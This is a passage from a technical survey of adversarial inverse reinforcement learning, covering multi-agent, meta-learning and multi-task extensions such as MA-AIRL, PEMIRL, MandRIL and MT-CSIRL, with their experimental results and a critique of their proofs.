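With four options, oIRL outperformed AIRL in every test. The gains were largest in tasks with natural stages, such as going round a block and then pushing it aside. With two options, oIRL did worse than AIRL on the amputated ant's running task. The paper gives no measure of variation for these scores.

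These tests do not show whether the learned rewards are disentangled, because disentangled and entangled rewards can produce the same policy in training. Options could also make a policy more adaptable whatever its reward. Testing the rewards would require training new policies on g_ω in the changed environments, and a comparison with OptionGAN would help show how much the split contributes. The theorem also does not cover the running tasks, because the ant's true reward includes action and contact penalties.

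### Why several agents need an equilibrium

A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to N agents. Each agent i has its own reward r_i(s,a), where a is the list of all agents' actions, and the next state depends on the whole list. An agent's optimal policy depends on what the others do. For example, whether it should drive on the left or the right depends on which side the others use. An IRL method must therefore assume that the experts are in some kind of equilibrium.

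The best-known solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject it because it assumes that agents never take suboptimal actions. A logistic quantal response equilibrium allows mistakes but makes better actions more likely. However, it defines the agents' policies only as the solution to a set of equations, and Yu and colleagues wanted a definition that gives each demonstration a probability based on the rewards.

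Yu and colleagues define the "logistic stochastic best response equilibrium" (LSBRE) through an imagined process of revision. In a game with a single move, the agents take turns choosing a new action in response to the others' current actions. Agent i chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λr_i), where r_i is its reward and larger values of λ mean fewer mistakes. The LSBRE is the distribution of joint actions that this process converges to after many rounds. For longer games, Yu and colleagues start from the last step and work backwards, replacing the reward with the value of each joint action. They set λ to 1, as in AIRL.

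For example, suppose two agents each choose left or right and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. In the LSBRE, their choices match 73% of the time, although each agent chooses left half the time. If they chose independently, as in a quantal response equilibrium, their choices would match only 50% of the time.

### Pseudolikelihood and one discriminator per agent

The LSBRE generally has no formula for the probability of a joint action. Even when all agents share a reward and a formula exists, its normalising constant is a sum over every joint action, of which ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the joint probability with a product of conditional ones, called a pseudolikelihood:

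Π_i π_i(a_i | a_−i, s),

where a_−i stands for the other agents' actions. Each factor involves only one agent's reward, and its normalising constant is a sum over that agent's own actions. Theorem 2 of the paper states that, with enough demonstrations, maximising this product leads to the same reward parameters as maximising the true likelihood.

The proof requires the conditional probabilities in the LSBRE to equal those the agents use when revising their choices. They are equal if all agents share a reward, but can differ greatly if the agents' interests conflict. Suppose the first agent gains 1 when the two choices match and the second gains 1 when they differ. If they revise in a fixed order with the second agent last, their choices differ 73% of the time. Pseudolikelihood then wrongly implies that the first agent prefers different choices. If they revise in random order, the choices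 match half the time and both agents appear indifferent.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional probabilities may be inconsistent, but cite results showing that they are nearly consistent when learned from enough data. In this game they are far from consistent. The problem should matter less when agents influence each other mainly through their positions over many steps, because each agent's choice then depends little on the other agents' current actions.

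The resulting method, multi-agent AIRL (MA-AIRL), trains a policy q_i and a discriminator for each agent:

D_i(s,a) = exp f_i(s,a) / (exp f_i(s,a) + q_i(a_i|s)).

Agent i's policy receives the reward f_i − log q_i, as in AIRL. The discriminator's score takes the joint action in the paper's objective, but only the agent's own action in the algorithm listing. In the matching game, the best score given the joint action is correctly 1 higher for a match than for a mismatch. Given only the agent's own action, the best score is constant, because expert and policy both choose left half the time. Even with the joint action, the learned policies match only half the time, because q_i cannot depend on the other agent's choice.

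### Only an analogy to the recovery theorem

Yu and colleagues also split the score into g_i(s,a) + γh_i(s') − h_i(s) to "mitigate the reward shaping effect", but they do not prove that g_i equals the true reward. Such a proof would face two obstacles.

One is that g_i depends on actions, so under deterministic dynamics it can compensate for any choice of h_i, as in single-agent AIRL.

Restricting g_i to states would remove that freedom, but the score could then no longer fit the expert in general. In a long deterministic game with state-only rewards, the conditional policy satisfies

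log π_i(a_i | a_−i, s) = r_i(s) + γW_i(s') − V_i(s, a_−i),

where V_i(s, a_−i) is agent i's value once it knows what the others are doing, and W_i(s') is the average of that value over the others' next actions. The last term depends on the other agents' actions, while h_i(s) does not. The recovery theorem therefore extends to MA-AIRL only by analogy.

### Measuring reward recovery by correlation

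Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in three simulated environments with moving particles. In "navigation", three agents try to cover three landmarks. In "communication", a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In "keep-away", an adversary tries to stop an agent from reaching a target. Each method received 200 demonstrations of 50 steps, from experts that Yu and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards. The baseline was MA-GAIL, the extension of GAIL that Song, Ren and colleagues had proposed in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

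MA-AIRL imitated the experts slightly better than MA-GAIL. In navigation, MA-AIRL scored −47.5 and MA-GAIL scored −52.8, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for random actions. In communication, they scored −12.73 and −12.81 respectively, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. In keep-away, MA-AIRL's adversary held the expert agent's score to −7.37, and MA-GAIL's held it to −6.92.

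Yu and colleagues measured reward recovery by correlating the learned and true returns of trajectories. They used g_i as the learned reward for MA-AIRL and log D for MA-GAIL. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a linear correlation and a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the returns. The table gives averages over the agents.

| Task | Linear, MA-GAIL | Linear, MA-AIRL | Rank, MA-GAIL | Rank, MA-AIRL |
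|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

In navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation was high at first and fell as training continued, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. This fits the theory, because MA-GAIL's discriminator, like GAIL's, approaches a constant output. The comparison supports AIRL's form of discriminator, but isolating the effect of the split would require comparing g_i with the unsplit score f_i.

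Correlating whole returns is also a poor way to detect shaping, because shaping terms mostly cancel over a trajectory and a heavily shaped reward can still correlate well with the true one. Yu and colleagues did not train new policies on the learned rewards under changed dynamics or against new opponents.

Gruver, Song and colleagues later addressed scale in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* by learning one shared reward function for a large and variable number of agents. Their method uses similarities in the agents' behaviour.

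### New opponents as new dynamics

Another approach is to treat the other agents as part of the environment. If their policies stay fixed, agent i faces an ordinary decision process whose transition probabilities average over the others' possible actions. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) use this approach to reduce a game with N agents to N single-agent IRL problems.

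Even in a deterministic game, an agent faces random transitions whenever the other agents randomise in ways that affect the next state, so Theorem C.1 does not apply. But if the agents choose independently and each is soft-optimal given the others' policies, we can use the kernel condition of Cao and colleagues to check whether their policies identify a state-only reward. AIRL would still have to average h over next states. Since a new opponent changes the dynamics an agent faces, a disentangled reward would also work against new opponents.

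Rewards without this property can fail, as in the game of chicken. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. Suppose an observer sees only the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. A learned reward that ignores the other driver's action can explain the second driver's behaviour by always favouring going straight, but two drivers with this reward would crash. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues suggest observing the same agent against different opponents or restricting the reward so that it can be identified from behaviour.

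*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that observing each agent in two groups can identify the agents' own rewards up to a constant, provided the groups produce sufficiently different dynamics and the observer knows how much each agent cares about the others' rewards. Varying the other agents in this way is the multi-agent counterpart of learning from two environments.

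In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) add an entropy bonus because one Nash equilibrium can fit many rewards. They state that the resulting games have a unique equilibrium, but in the matching game this is true only if the bonus is large enough. At λ = 4, independent agents have three equilibria: both choose left 98% of the time, both choose right 98% of the time, or both choose at random.

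Even a unique equilibrium may not identify the reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies entropy-regularised two-player zero-sum games and gives a rank condition that, under the paper's assumptions, is necessary and sufficient for the reward to be unique. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a game where one player responds to another's policy. If a single pair of policies does not determine the responder's exact reward, the goal is instead to find a reward that produces approximately the same best responses.

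## Inferring a new task's reward from few demonstrations

AIRL learns every reward from scratch. Fu and colleagues gave it 50 demonstrations of each imitation task, and a robot that has to push objects to many places would need a new set for each place. Meta-learning reduces the number of demonstrations a new task needs by using demonstrations of related tasks. During meta-training, the learner is trained on many tasks from one family, such as pushing a mug to 100 positions. At meta-test time, it has to infer a new task's reward from one or a few demonstrations.

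One demonstration can be enough because the learner only has to identify which reward, from a family it already knows, the expert is following. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between visiting A and visiting B. In half the training tasks, the reward for visiting A is 2 higher than for visiting B, and in the other half it is 2 lower, so a soft-optimal expert chooses the better state 88% of the time. If a new demonstration contains ten choices, eight of them for A, the odds that A is the better state are e^12, or about 160,000 to 1.

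The same inference goes wrong for a task outside the family. An expert who is indifferent between A and B could easily choose A six times out of ten, and the learner would then be 98% sure that A is worth 2 more than B.

Different rewards can fit the same policy. Demonstrations from experts who share a reward but face different dynamics can resolve this ambiguity, but in meta-learning the tasks usually have different rewards and the same dynamics. Each task then adds its own unknown value function, so demonstrations of other tasks do not resolve the ambiguity by themselves. A method meant to learn transferable rewards therefore still needs a restriction like AIRL's, which makes the reward depend only on state.

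### A context variable for the task

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, extend AIRL in this way. Their method, PEMIRL, describes each task by a context variable m, a short list of numbers that could encode the position of a goal, for example. It has three learned parts:

- an inference network q(m|τ), which reads a demonstration τ and gives a probability distribution over contexts
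- a score that takes the context as an extra input, f = g(s,m) + γh(s',m) − h(s,m)
- a policy π(a|s,m)

The discriminator has the same form as AIRL's, except that the score and the policy also depend on m. The demonstrations don't have to be labeled or even grouped by task. The learner does have to run its policy in the training environment, and the method assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics and starting states.

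For a new task, q infers a context from a single demonstration. An engineer then fixes this context in the reward and trains a new policy on that reward. The paper's listing uses the whole score f here, which includes the shaping term as well as the reward term g. As with AIRL, keeping the shaping doesn't change the optimal policy in a new environment, although it may slow learning.

### The mutual-information term

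A score that takes m as an input may still not depend on it. In the example with A and B, a score that doesn't depend on m would have to fit all the demonstrations at once. Because the experts choose A half the time overall, it would give A and B the same reward.

PEMIRL therefore also maximises the mutual information between the context and the trajectories that the learned reward produces,

I(m;τ) = E[log p_θ(m|τ) − log p(m)].

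Here p(m) is the distribution of tasks, θ is the parameters of the score, and p_θ(τ|m) is the trajectory model of maximum-entropy IRL with f as the reward. The mutual information measures how much a trajectory reveals about its context. It is zero if the reward does not depend on m. With two equally common tasks, its maximum is log 2, about 0.69, reached when the task can be identified from any trajectory.

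Computing p_θ(m|τ) exactly is infeasible, so the inference network stands in for it. With ψ for the parameters of q and p_E for the distribution of the expert's trajectories, the full objective is to maximise

−E_{p(m)}[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] + E_{m∼p(m), τ∼p_θ(τ|m)}[log q_ψ(m|τ)].

The first term is ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL for each task, which AIRL's discriminator approximates. The second, L_info, is the average log-probability that q assigns to the context that generated a trajectory. Yu and colleagues derive the sum by maximising I(m;τ) under two constraints, that the first divergence is zero and that q matches p_θ(m|τ). When both constraints have a multiplier of 1, log p_θ(m|τ) cancels and leaves log q. L_info plus the entropy of m is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is exact when q equals p_θ(m|τ).

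The two terms conflict slightly. The true rewards maximise the first, but the second can still increase if the tasks become easier to tell apart, so the objective favours rewards that exaggerate the differences between tasks. If each demonstration in the A and B example contains only one choice and L_info has its full weight, the best learned difference between A and B is 3.6 instead of 2. With the weight of 0.1 that Yu and colleagues use in their experiments, it would be 2.2. Longer demonstrations reduce the distortion because they already make the context easy to recognise.

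### Estimating the gradients

In each iteration, PEMIRL samples two batches of demonstrations. It infers contexts from the first batch and runs the policy with each context held fixed for the whole episode. It then makes four updates.

1. The inference network follows the gradient E[∂ log q_ψ(m|τ)]. This is supervised learning, in which q learns to recognise from a trajectory which context the policy was given.
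2. The score follows the gradient of L_info with respect to θ, E[log q(m|τ) · (Σ_t ∂f(τ) − E_τ'[Σ_t ∂f(τ')])], where τ' is another trajectory with the same context.
3. The score also follows the usual discriminator loss, with the second batch of demonstrations as positive examples and the policy's steps as negative ones.
4. The policy improves by TRPO on the reward log D − log(1 − D). The listing prints log D alone, but the paper's proof requires the difference.

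The second update is less direct than the first because changing θ changes the distribution of trajectories. This update raises the score of trajectories from which q recovers the context better than average and lowers the score of the others.

Both gradients of L_info require samples from p_θ(τ|m), which are obtained by running the policy. The paper's Lemma 1 justifies using these samples if the policy is optimal for the current score and the dynamics are deterministic. With random transitions, the trajectory model gives too much weight to lucky outcomes, so even an optimal policy's samples would not follow p_θ(τ|m).

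PEMIRL's procedure also differs from its objective. The derivation drops the entropy of m as a constant, because p(m) is a fixed part of the problem. But p(m) is unknown, so PEMIRL replaces it by running q on the demonstrations. If contexts were discrete and q assigned the same one to every demonstration, log q would reach its maximum of zero even though the context carried no information. In the listing, only L_info trains q, so nothing there would correct this. Yu and colleagues start from an inference network already trained by imitation, where the context has to help predict the expert's actions, and this probably prevents the collapse.

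### No recovery theorem of its own

The reward term g depends on the state and the context but not on the action, so PEMIRL keeps AIRL's restriction. Yu and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues' Theorem C.1 instead of proving that g recovers the true reward.

That theorem also applies to a fixed context if all its conditions hold and the context represents exactly one task. Then g(s,m) = r(s,m) + c(m), where the constant c(m) can differ between tasks. This difference is harmless as long as the engineer uses one context at a time and the agent can't end the episode. However, the theorem does not account for L_info, which moves the score away from the expert's advantage.

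A new task raises two further problems. No training demonstration has constrained g at the new context, so the reward there depends on how g interpolates between the training tasks. The inference network must also identify the right context. If it infers the wrong goal, the resulting reward will transfer to new dynamics but describe the wrong task.

### PEMIRL's experiments

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated settings: a point mass that must reach a goal behind a barrier, an ant, a robot arm that sweeps an object to a goal, and a Sawyer robot arm that pushes a mug. The ant has only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so this setting doesn't test inference about an unfamiliar task. The other settings each have 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks.

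The baselines include meta-imitation learning (Meta-IL), which infers a context in the same way but copies the expert's actions. Meta-InfoGAIL adds an adversarial discriminator to Meta-IL. Ordinary AIRL was trained on the demonstrations of all tasks together, without a context. The table gives the average return of each policy after one demonstration, with no change in dynamics.

| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer pusher |
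|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL without context | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |

PEMIRL clearly leads only on the sweeper task. When the environment doesn't change, learning a reward improves imitation little over Meta-InfoGAIL in these experiments.

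Yu and colleagues repeated the transfer tests of Fu and colleagues, but the learner had to infer the task. After the demonstration, they moved the barrier or disabled the ant's front legs, then either ran the old policy or trained a new one with TRPO on the inferred reward.

| Method | Carried over | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL | policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
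| Meta-InfoGAIL | policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL | policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| AIRL without context | reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | reward | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL | reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | none | −5.37 | 331.17 |

On a scale where PEMIRL's copied policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%, a policy trained on its inferred reward scores 84% in the maze and 53% with the ant. In the original single-task tests, AIRL scored 98% in the maze and 51% with the ant on a similar scale.

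The strongest evidence is that PEMIRL's policy and reward came from the same training run, but only the reward was useful after the change. The other two rewards are weak baselines. AIRL without a context has no information about where the goal is, and Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator, as the paper describes it, takes only the state and action as input, so its output can't depend on the goal either. AIRL trained on the single demonstration of the new task would have been a more informative baseline, because it would show how much the other tasks contribute. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the state-only restriction, because they don't include a version of PEMIRL with an action-dependent g.

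Further tests in the changed maze compare variants of PEMIRL. Without the mutual-information term, the return fell from −14.13 to −39.24, well below that of a copied policy. The standard version had scored −9.04 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the gap, which is several times the standard deviation of either result. At −14.13, PEMIRL would be at 63% of the scale instead of 84%. Changing the length of the context mattered less, and returns with one, three and five numbers were between −10.58 and −15.41. Random noise in the movement lowered the return to −17.39, compared with −30.58 for Meta-IL.

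PEMIRL needs many simulated steps even when it infers a new task's reward from a single demonstration. In the maze, meta-training took about 32 million steps, and training the new policy on the inferred reward took another 5.4 million, compared with 4 million on the true reward. For the disabled ant, the new policy needed 18 million steps, compared with 15 million on the true reward.

### SMILe adapts the policy

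*SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) also conditions an adversarial method on demonstrations, but its goal is to learn a policy. An encoder turns one or more demonstrations into a context, which both the discriminator and the policy receive as input. SMILe trains the encoder through the discriminator's classification loss. For each task, the discriminator receives the expert's steps together with a context from the same task, so the demonstrations must already be grouped by task. This grouping lets the encoder learn directly what distinguishes the tasks, and SMILe needs no mutual-information term.

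SMILe uses AIRL's reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier with no reward term to extract. At test time only the context changes, and the policy acts on it without further reinforcement learning.

In one experiment, a simulated Half-Cheetah had to run at the speed shown in the demonstrations. The target speeds were between 0.05 and 2.95. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target speed by an average of 0.18, compared with 0.93 for a behavioural-cloning version.

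Another experiment varied the dynamics of a two-legged walker, with 50 versions for training and 25 for testing. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0 is the performance of a policy trained on the standard walker and 1 is that of an expert trained for each version. SMILe scored 0.71 and behavioural cloning −0.40. The policy received a demonstration from each new environment, so an expert had already shown how to walk there. AIRL's transfer tests differ because no expert has acted under the new dynamics, and the agent has to find its own solution.

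SMILe also has a "state-only" version, which scored 0.74 with the walker. Here the term instead means that the discriminator takes the current and next states as input, because the expert's actions are missing from the data. A function of both states can still contain shaping. Ghasemipour and colleagues did not train new policies on any of their discriminators, so their results don't show whether a reward could be reused.

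### Gradient-based methods adapt the reward network

A third approach has no context variable and instead changes the weights of the reward network. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for initial weights θ from which a few gradient steps lead to a good reward for any task in the family. For each training task, their method, MandRIL, takes a step on some of the demonstrations,

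φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ),

where L is the negative log-likelihood of maximum-entropy IRL and α the step size. It then adjusts θ so that the new weights φ give a high likelihood to other demonstrations of the same task. At test time, it takes up to 20 such steps on the new demonstrations.

The gradient of L depends on how often an agent that is optimal for the current reward would visit each state. MandRIL computes these frequencies by dynamic programming and differentiates through the result. It therefore needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states, whereas PEMIRL only needs to run a policy. Gleave and Habryka had combined a similar gradient-based approach with AIRL, retraining the discriminator and the policy for every task. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that this required a lot of computation and that the hardest test was a version of Mountain Car, a one-dimensional control problem.

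Starting from θ and stopping early works like a prior over rewards. If each step removes 10% of the remaining error in some weight, 12% of the original error is left after 20 steps. A change to the reward that doesn't affect the policy has no gradient, so the starting value completely determines that part of the reward. The training tasks therefore determine, through θ, whatever the new demonstrations don't, including any shaping. This helps in a new environment only if the training tasks determined that part correctly.

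Xu and colleagues tested rewards as well as policies. In SpriteWorld, a top-down navigation game, a network had to learn from images which object is the goal, which objects are obstacles and which terrain the expert prefers. The demonstrations came from one arrangement of the objects, and a planner optimised the learned reward in another. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did best, but IRL from scratch caught up at about 20.

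Tests in simulated houses used first-person images and five demonstrations per task. In some tasks the agent only had to navigate to a place, and in others it also had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The table gives the success rate of the optimal policy for each learned reward.

| Houses and task | IRL from scratch | MandRIL before adaptation | MandRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar houses, navigate | 87.9% | 35.3% | 90.7% |
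| Familiar houses, pick and carry | 42.4% | 6.0% | 52.3% |
| New houses, navigate | 89.9% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| New houses, pick and carry | 48.1% | 4.3% | 56.3% |

Meta-training improved results on the harder task by 8 to 10 percentage points but made little difference to navigation. The paper reports overall rates for MandRIL of 77.3% in familiar houses and 82.6% in new ones. These are too high to be consistent with its rates on the separate tasks, which would average about 72% and 80% with the mix of tasks implied by the other methods' results.

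### Later tests

PEMIRL did poorly in an independent test. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared ten methods on nine navigation and manipulation tasks with varying starting positions and object layouts. Each method received between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the target task, and most also received many more demonstrations of related tasks.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
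| PEMIRL | 11.0% |
| AIRL with a demonstration-conditioned discriminator | 26.1% |
| Behavioural cloning conditioned on a demonstration | 40.7% |
| MPG, Liu and Zhang's method | 81.2% |

The comparison put PEMIRL at a disadvantage. It had to spread a fixed training budget over the environments of all the tasks, although it was scored on only one target task. The other methods also started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, which PEMIRL could not do because its policy depends on the inferred context. Liu and Zhang attribute the low score to the demands of meta-training. They measured each policy's success in the environment where it was trained, so the result is not direct evidence about PEMIRL's inferred rewards. It suggests that PEMIRL is a poor choice for someone who needs to learn just one new task.

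MPG does well by giving up a reusable reward. Its policy receives

d(s,a) + λ[p(s) − p(s')],

where d is a discriminator's estimate that the action fits the demonstrated task, and p, between 0 and 1, estimates how far a state is from those the expert visits. Without discounting, the second part is potential shaping with Φ = −λp, so it guides the agent back to familiar states without changing which policy is best. With a discount factor γ, it also contains a penalty of (1 − γ)λp(s'). Liu and Zhang set λ to 100, so at γ = 0.99 this penalty could reach 1 per step. Both d and p keep changing along with the policy, and Liu and Zhang write that the resulting reward cannot train a new policy from scratch.

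*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends PEMIRL's objective to very large groups of agents. A mean field game replaces the individual agents with μ, the population's distribution over states. The context m describes which of several games the population is playing, and the learned reward depends on the state, the action, μ and m. Because the reward depends on the action, AIRL's recovery theorem would not apply even with a single agent.

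The method estimates a separate population distribution for each context by counting how often demonstrations visit each state, weighting each demonstration by q(m|τ). The printed formula doesn't divide by the probability of the context, so with two equally common contexts, each estimated distribution would sum to ½ instead of 1.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulated models of an epidemic, malware and business investment. To test each learned reward, they computed the equilibrium it produces and compared that equilibrium's policy and true return with the expert's. The method came closer to the expert than two methods without a context. But the dynamics were the same as in training, and when the dynamics don't change, an action-dependent reward can succeed by encoding the expert's policy.

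They also applied the method to taxi records from part of Queens in New York, with two contexts for drivers with different preferences. The learned policy raised average profit by 2.3% to 3.4% over an earlier economic model. Both profits were calculated with a context-dependent neural network, so the gain depends on that network being accurate. The drivers' true rewards are unknown, so the results can't be checked against a known reward as they could in the simulations.

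## Learning from demonstrations of many tasks at once

Demonstrations of other tasks in the same environment do not by themselves make a reward less ambiguous, but they might help if the rewards are related, for example because all the tasks share a component.

### What tasks reveal about each other

Suppose the reward for task t is k_t(s,a) + c(s,a), where the observer knows k_t and all tasks share the unknown c. Route planning roughly fits this form, because each trip has its own known destination and drivers' road preferences carry over between trips. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a Google Maps project that learned such preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

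With 16 states, 4 actions and ten such tasks, the experts' policies supply 480 independent numbers for the 64 unknown entries of c, but 16 of those entries remain free. Adding potential shaping to c adds the same shaping to every task's reward, which leaves all ten policies unchanged. One policy already determines c up to shaping, and so predicts the other nine. The observer can use those nine to test the assumption that all the tasks share c, but with perfect data they add no information about c.

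In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, for example, let c be a penalty of 0.5 for moving, whatever the task. Shaping with potentials of 0 in L and 1 in R turns this into a reward of 0.4 for moving from L to R and penalties of 1.5 for moving back and 0.1 for staying in R. Both versions give the right policy for every task in this environment, including new ones, so demonstrations there can't distinguish them. But if the move from L breaks and leaves the agent in L, the shaped version might give it a reward of 0.4 for every failed attempt.

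Sharing features across tasks makes rewards much easier to estimate but doesn't remove their ambiguity either. If every reward is a weighted sum of three unknown features, ten tasks have 222 unknowns, compared with 640 if the rewards are unrelated. But adding shaping to each feature still doesn't change any policy. Sorting experts into a few types likewise provides more data about each type's reward without removing its ambiguity.

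More tasks help in practice because their experts visit different states and take different actions. Adversarial training often learns wrong rewards in states that neither the expert nor the policy visits, and varied tasks leave fewer such states.

### A reward component shared by all tasks

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split the reward into k_t and c in this way. They call c the "common-sense" reward because it describes how a robot should behave whatever its task, such as by handling delicate objects with care. Their method, MT-CSIRL, trains a separate policy π_t for each task and one shared function f, using the discriminators

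D_t = exp(f + k_t) / (exp(f + k_t) + π_t(a|s)).

They tested it on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with two simple versions of c. One rewarded moving the end of the arm at a speed of 0.8, and the other rewarded actions of size 3, measured by the sum of absolute values. AIRL's state-only reward term could represent neither, because the speed depends on two successive positions and the size depends on the action.

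MT-CSIRL's own policy learned the desired behaviour from 60,000 trajectories of an expert on one task. A new agent trained from scratch on k_t + f did not learn it, even with the same task and target position. The correlation between f and the true c was 0.18.

Shaping could lower this correlation, but it can't explain why the new agent failed, since neither the task nor the dynamics had changed. More likely, f was wrong in states a new agent visits early in training, as in the maze tests where AIRL's reward failed before the wall had moved. The two agents also received different rewards. Glazer and colleagues multiplied f by k_t/k_max while training the first policy, where k_max is the largest possible task reward, to stop f from disrupting early learning, but the new agent received f at full weight.

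Next, they learned f from five experts who performed the same task with different targets. On new targets, new agents trained with f reached 82–93% of the desired speed and 90–92% of the desired action size. On a different task, these figures fell to 20–50% and 43–63%. Agents trained without a common-sense reward reached 40% and 52% in a later test, so f seems to have had little useful effect outside its own task.

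In the last experiment, the function f was learned from demonstrations of six tasks with five targets each, and new agents then used it on a seventh task.

| Training on the unseen task | Speed (target 0.8) | Success, speed test | Action size (target 3) | Success, action test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true c | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
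| Multi-task AIRL | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
| Task reward and learned f | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned f closed 76% of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in action size between agents trained without c and those trained with the true c. Its correlation with the true c was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. The agents were trained from scratch on the learned reward, so this is a gain in transfer to new tasks. The number of experts rose from 5 to 30 along with the variety of tasks, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more experts from the effect of more varied tasks.

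Multi-task AIRL, which Glazer and colleagues liken to Gleave and Habryka's *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), had to learn the whole reward for each task. It did poorly even when given demonstrations of the test task, which suggests that much of MT-CSIRL's advantage came from knowing k_t.

The form of the discriminator may explain why variety helps. If training on one task converges, f equals log π_t − k_t. When the expert's entropy bonus has a weight of 1, this is c plus shaping by the expert's value function. With a weight of 0.1, it would be 10c + 9k_t plus shaping, so f could consist mostly of the task reward k_t, which it was supposed to leave out. A single f cannot match many different task rewards and value functions at once, so training on varied tasks reduces how much of them f contains. Different targets for one task have similar rewards, so more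 of the task reward can stay in f.

For the same reason, a shared f generally can't fit all the experts exactly. It would help to give each task its own shaping term, making the score k_t + g(s,a) + γh_t(s') − h_t(s). With g = c, this fits every expert if the dynamics are deterministic and the entropy weight is 1. The shared term g would still be ambiguous up to shaping unless the tasks also differed in their dynamics. Meta-World's tasks may differ enough, since a drawer and a wall react differently to the same movement of the arm.

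### Unlabelled tasks and skills

MT-CSIRL has to know which task each demonstration shows. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from unlabelled sequences of states and actions. Their method, MH-AIRL, infers a context variable m for each demonstration, as PEMIRL does, and also an option ω_t for each step. The agent chooses an option again at every step, taking the previous one into account:

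π(ω_t, a_t | s_t, ω_{t−1}, m) = π_high(ω_t | s_t, ω_{t−1}, m) · π_low(a_t | s_t, ω_t, m).

The state and the previous option together form an enlarged state, and the new option and the action form an enlarged action. AIRL's single-step discriminator then applies without further changes.

Training alternates between two steps. Inference networks first sample a context and a sequence of options for each demonstration. MH-AIRL then treats these samples as labels while it updates the discriminator, the policy and the inference networks. The policy maximises

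α₁L_MI + α₂L_DI + α₃L_IL,

where the α's are weights and L_IL is the usual AIRL reward. L_MI plays the same role as PEMIRL's mutual-information term. L_DI is its counterpart for options, but the network has to infer each option from the trajectory up to that point, without seeing what happens later.

MH-AIRL's score has no separate reward and shaping terms. At convergence it is the log-probability of the expert's option and action, so it doesn't provide a reward for a new environment. The score could be split into these two terms, and the problem with ending options that undermines oIRL's proof would not arise, because MH-AIRL makes choosing an option part of every action. If the demonstrations recorded the expert's options and the other conditions of Theorem C.1 held, this modified method could recover a reward that depends on the state and the previous option. But when the options are inferred,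 different ways of dividing the same behaviour into options can lead to different rewards.

*Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a shaping term, along with a reward for each inferred sub-task. But this reward also depends on the action, so it can compensate for any choice of shaping term, as in AIRL with a state-action reward.

Chen and colleagues tested MH-AIRL on three simulated robots and in a kitchen environment. Half-Cheetah had to reach a series of speeds, a walker had to do the same with varying body mass, and an ant had to reach a goal through intermediate points. In the kitchen, humans provided the demonstrations, and each task was a sequence of four chores. The table gives average returns on the test tasks.

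| Method | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 377 | 400 | 1,593 | 400 |
| MH-AIRL | 293 | 358 | 1,531 | 353 |
| With GAIL's discriminator instead | 211 | 269 | 1,065 | 212 |
| Without the context variable | 127 | 225 | 534 | 84 |

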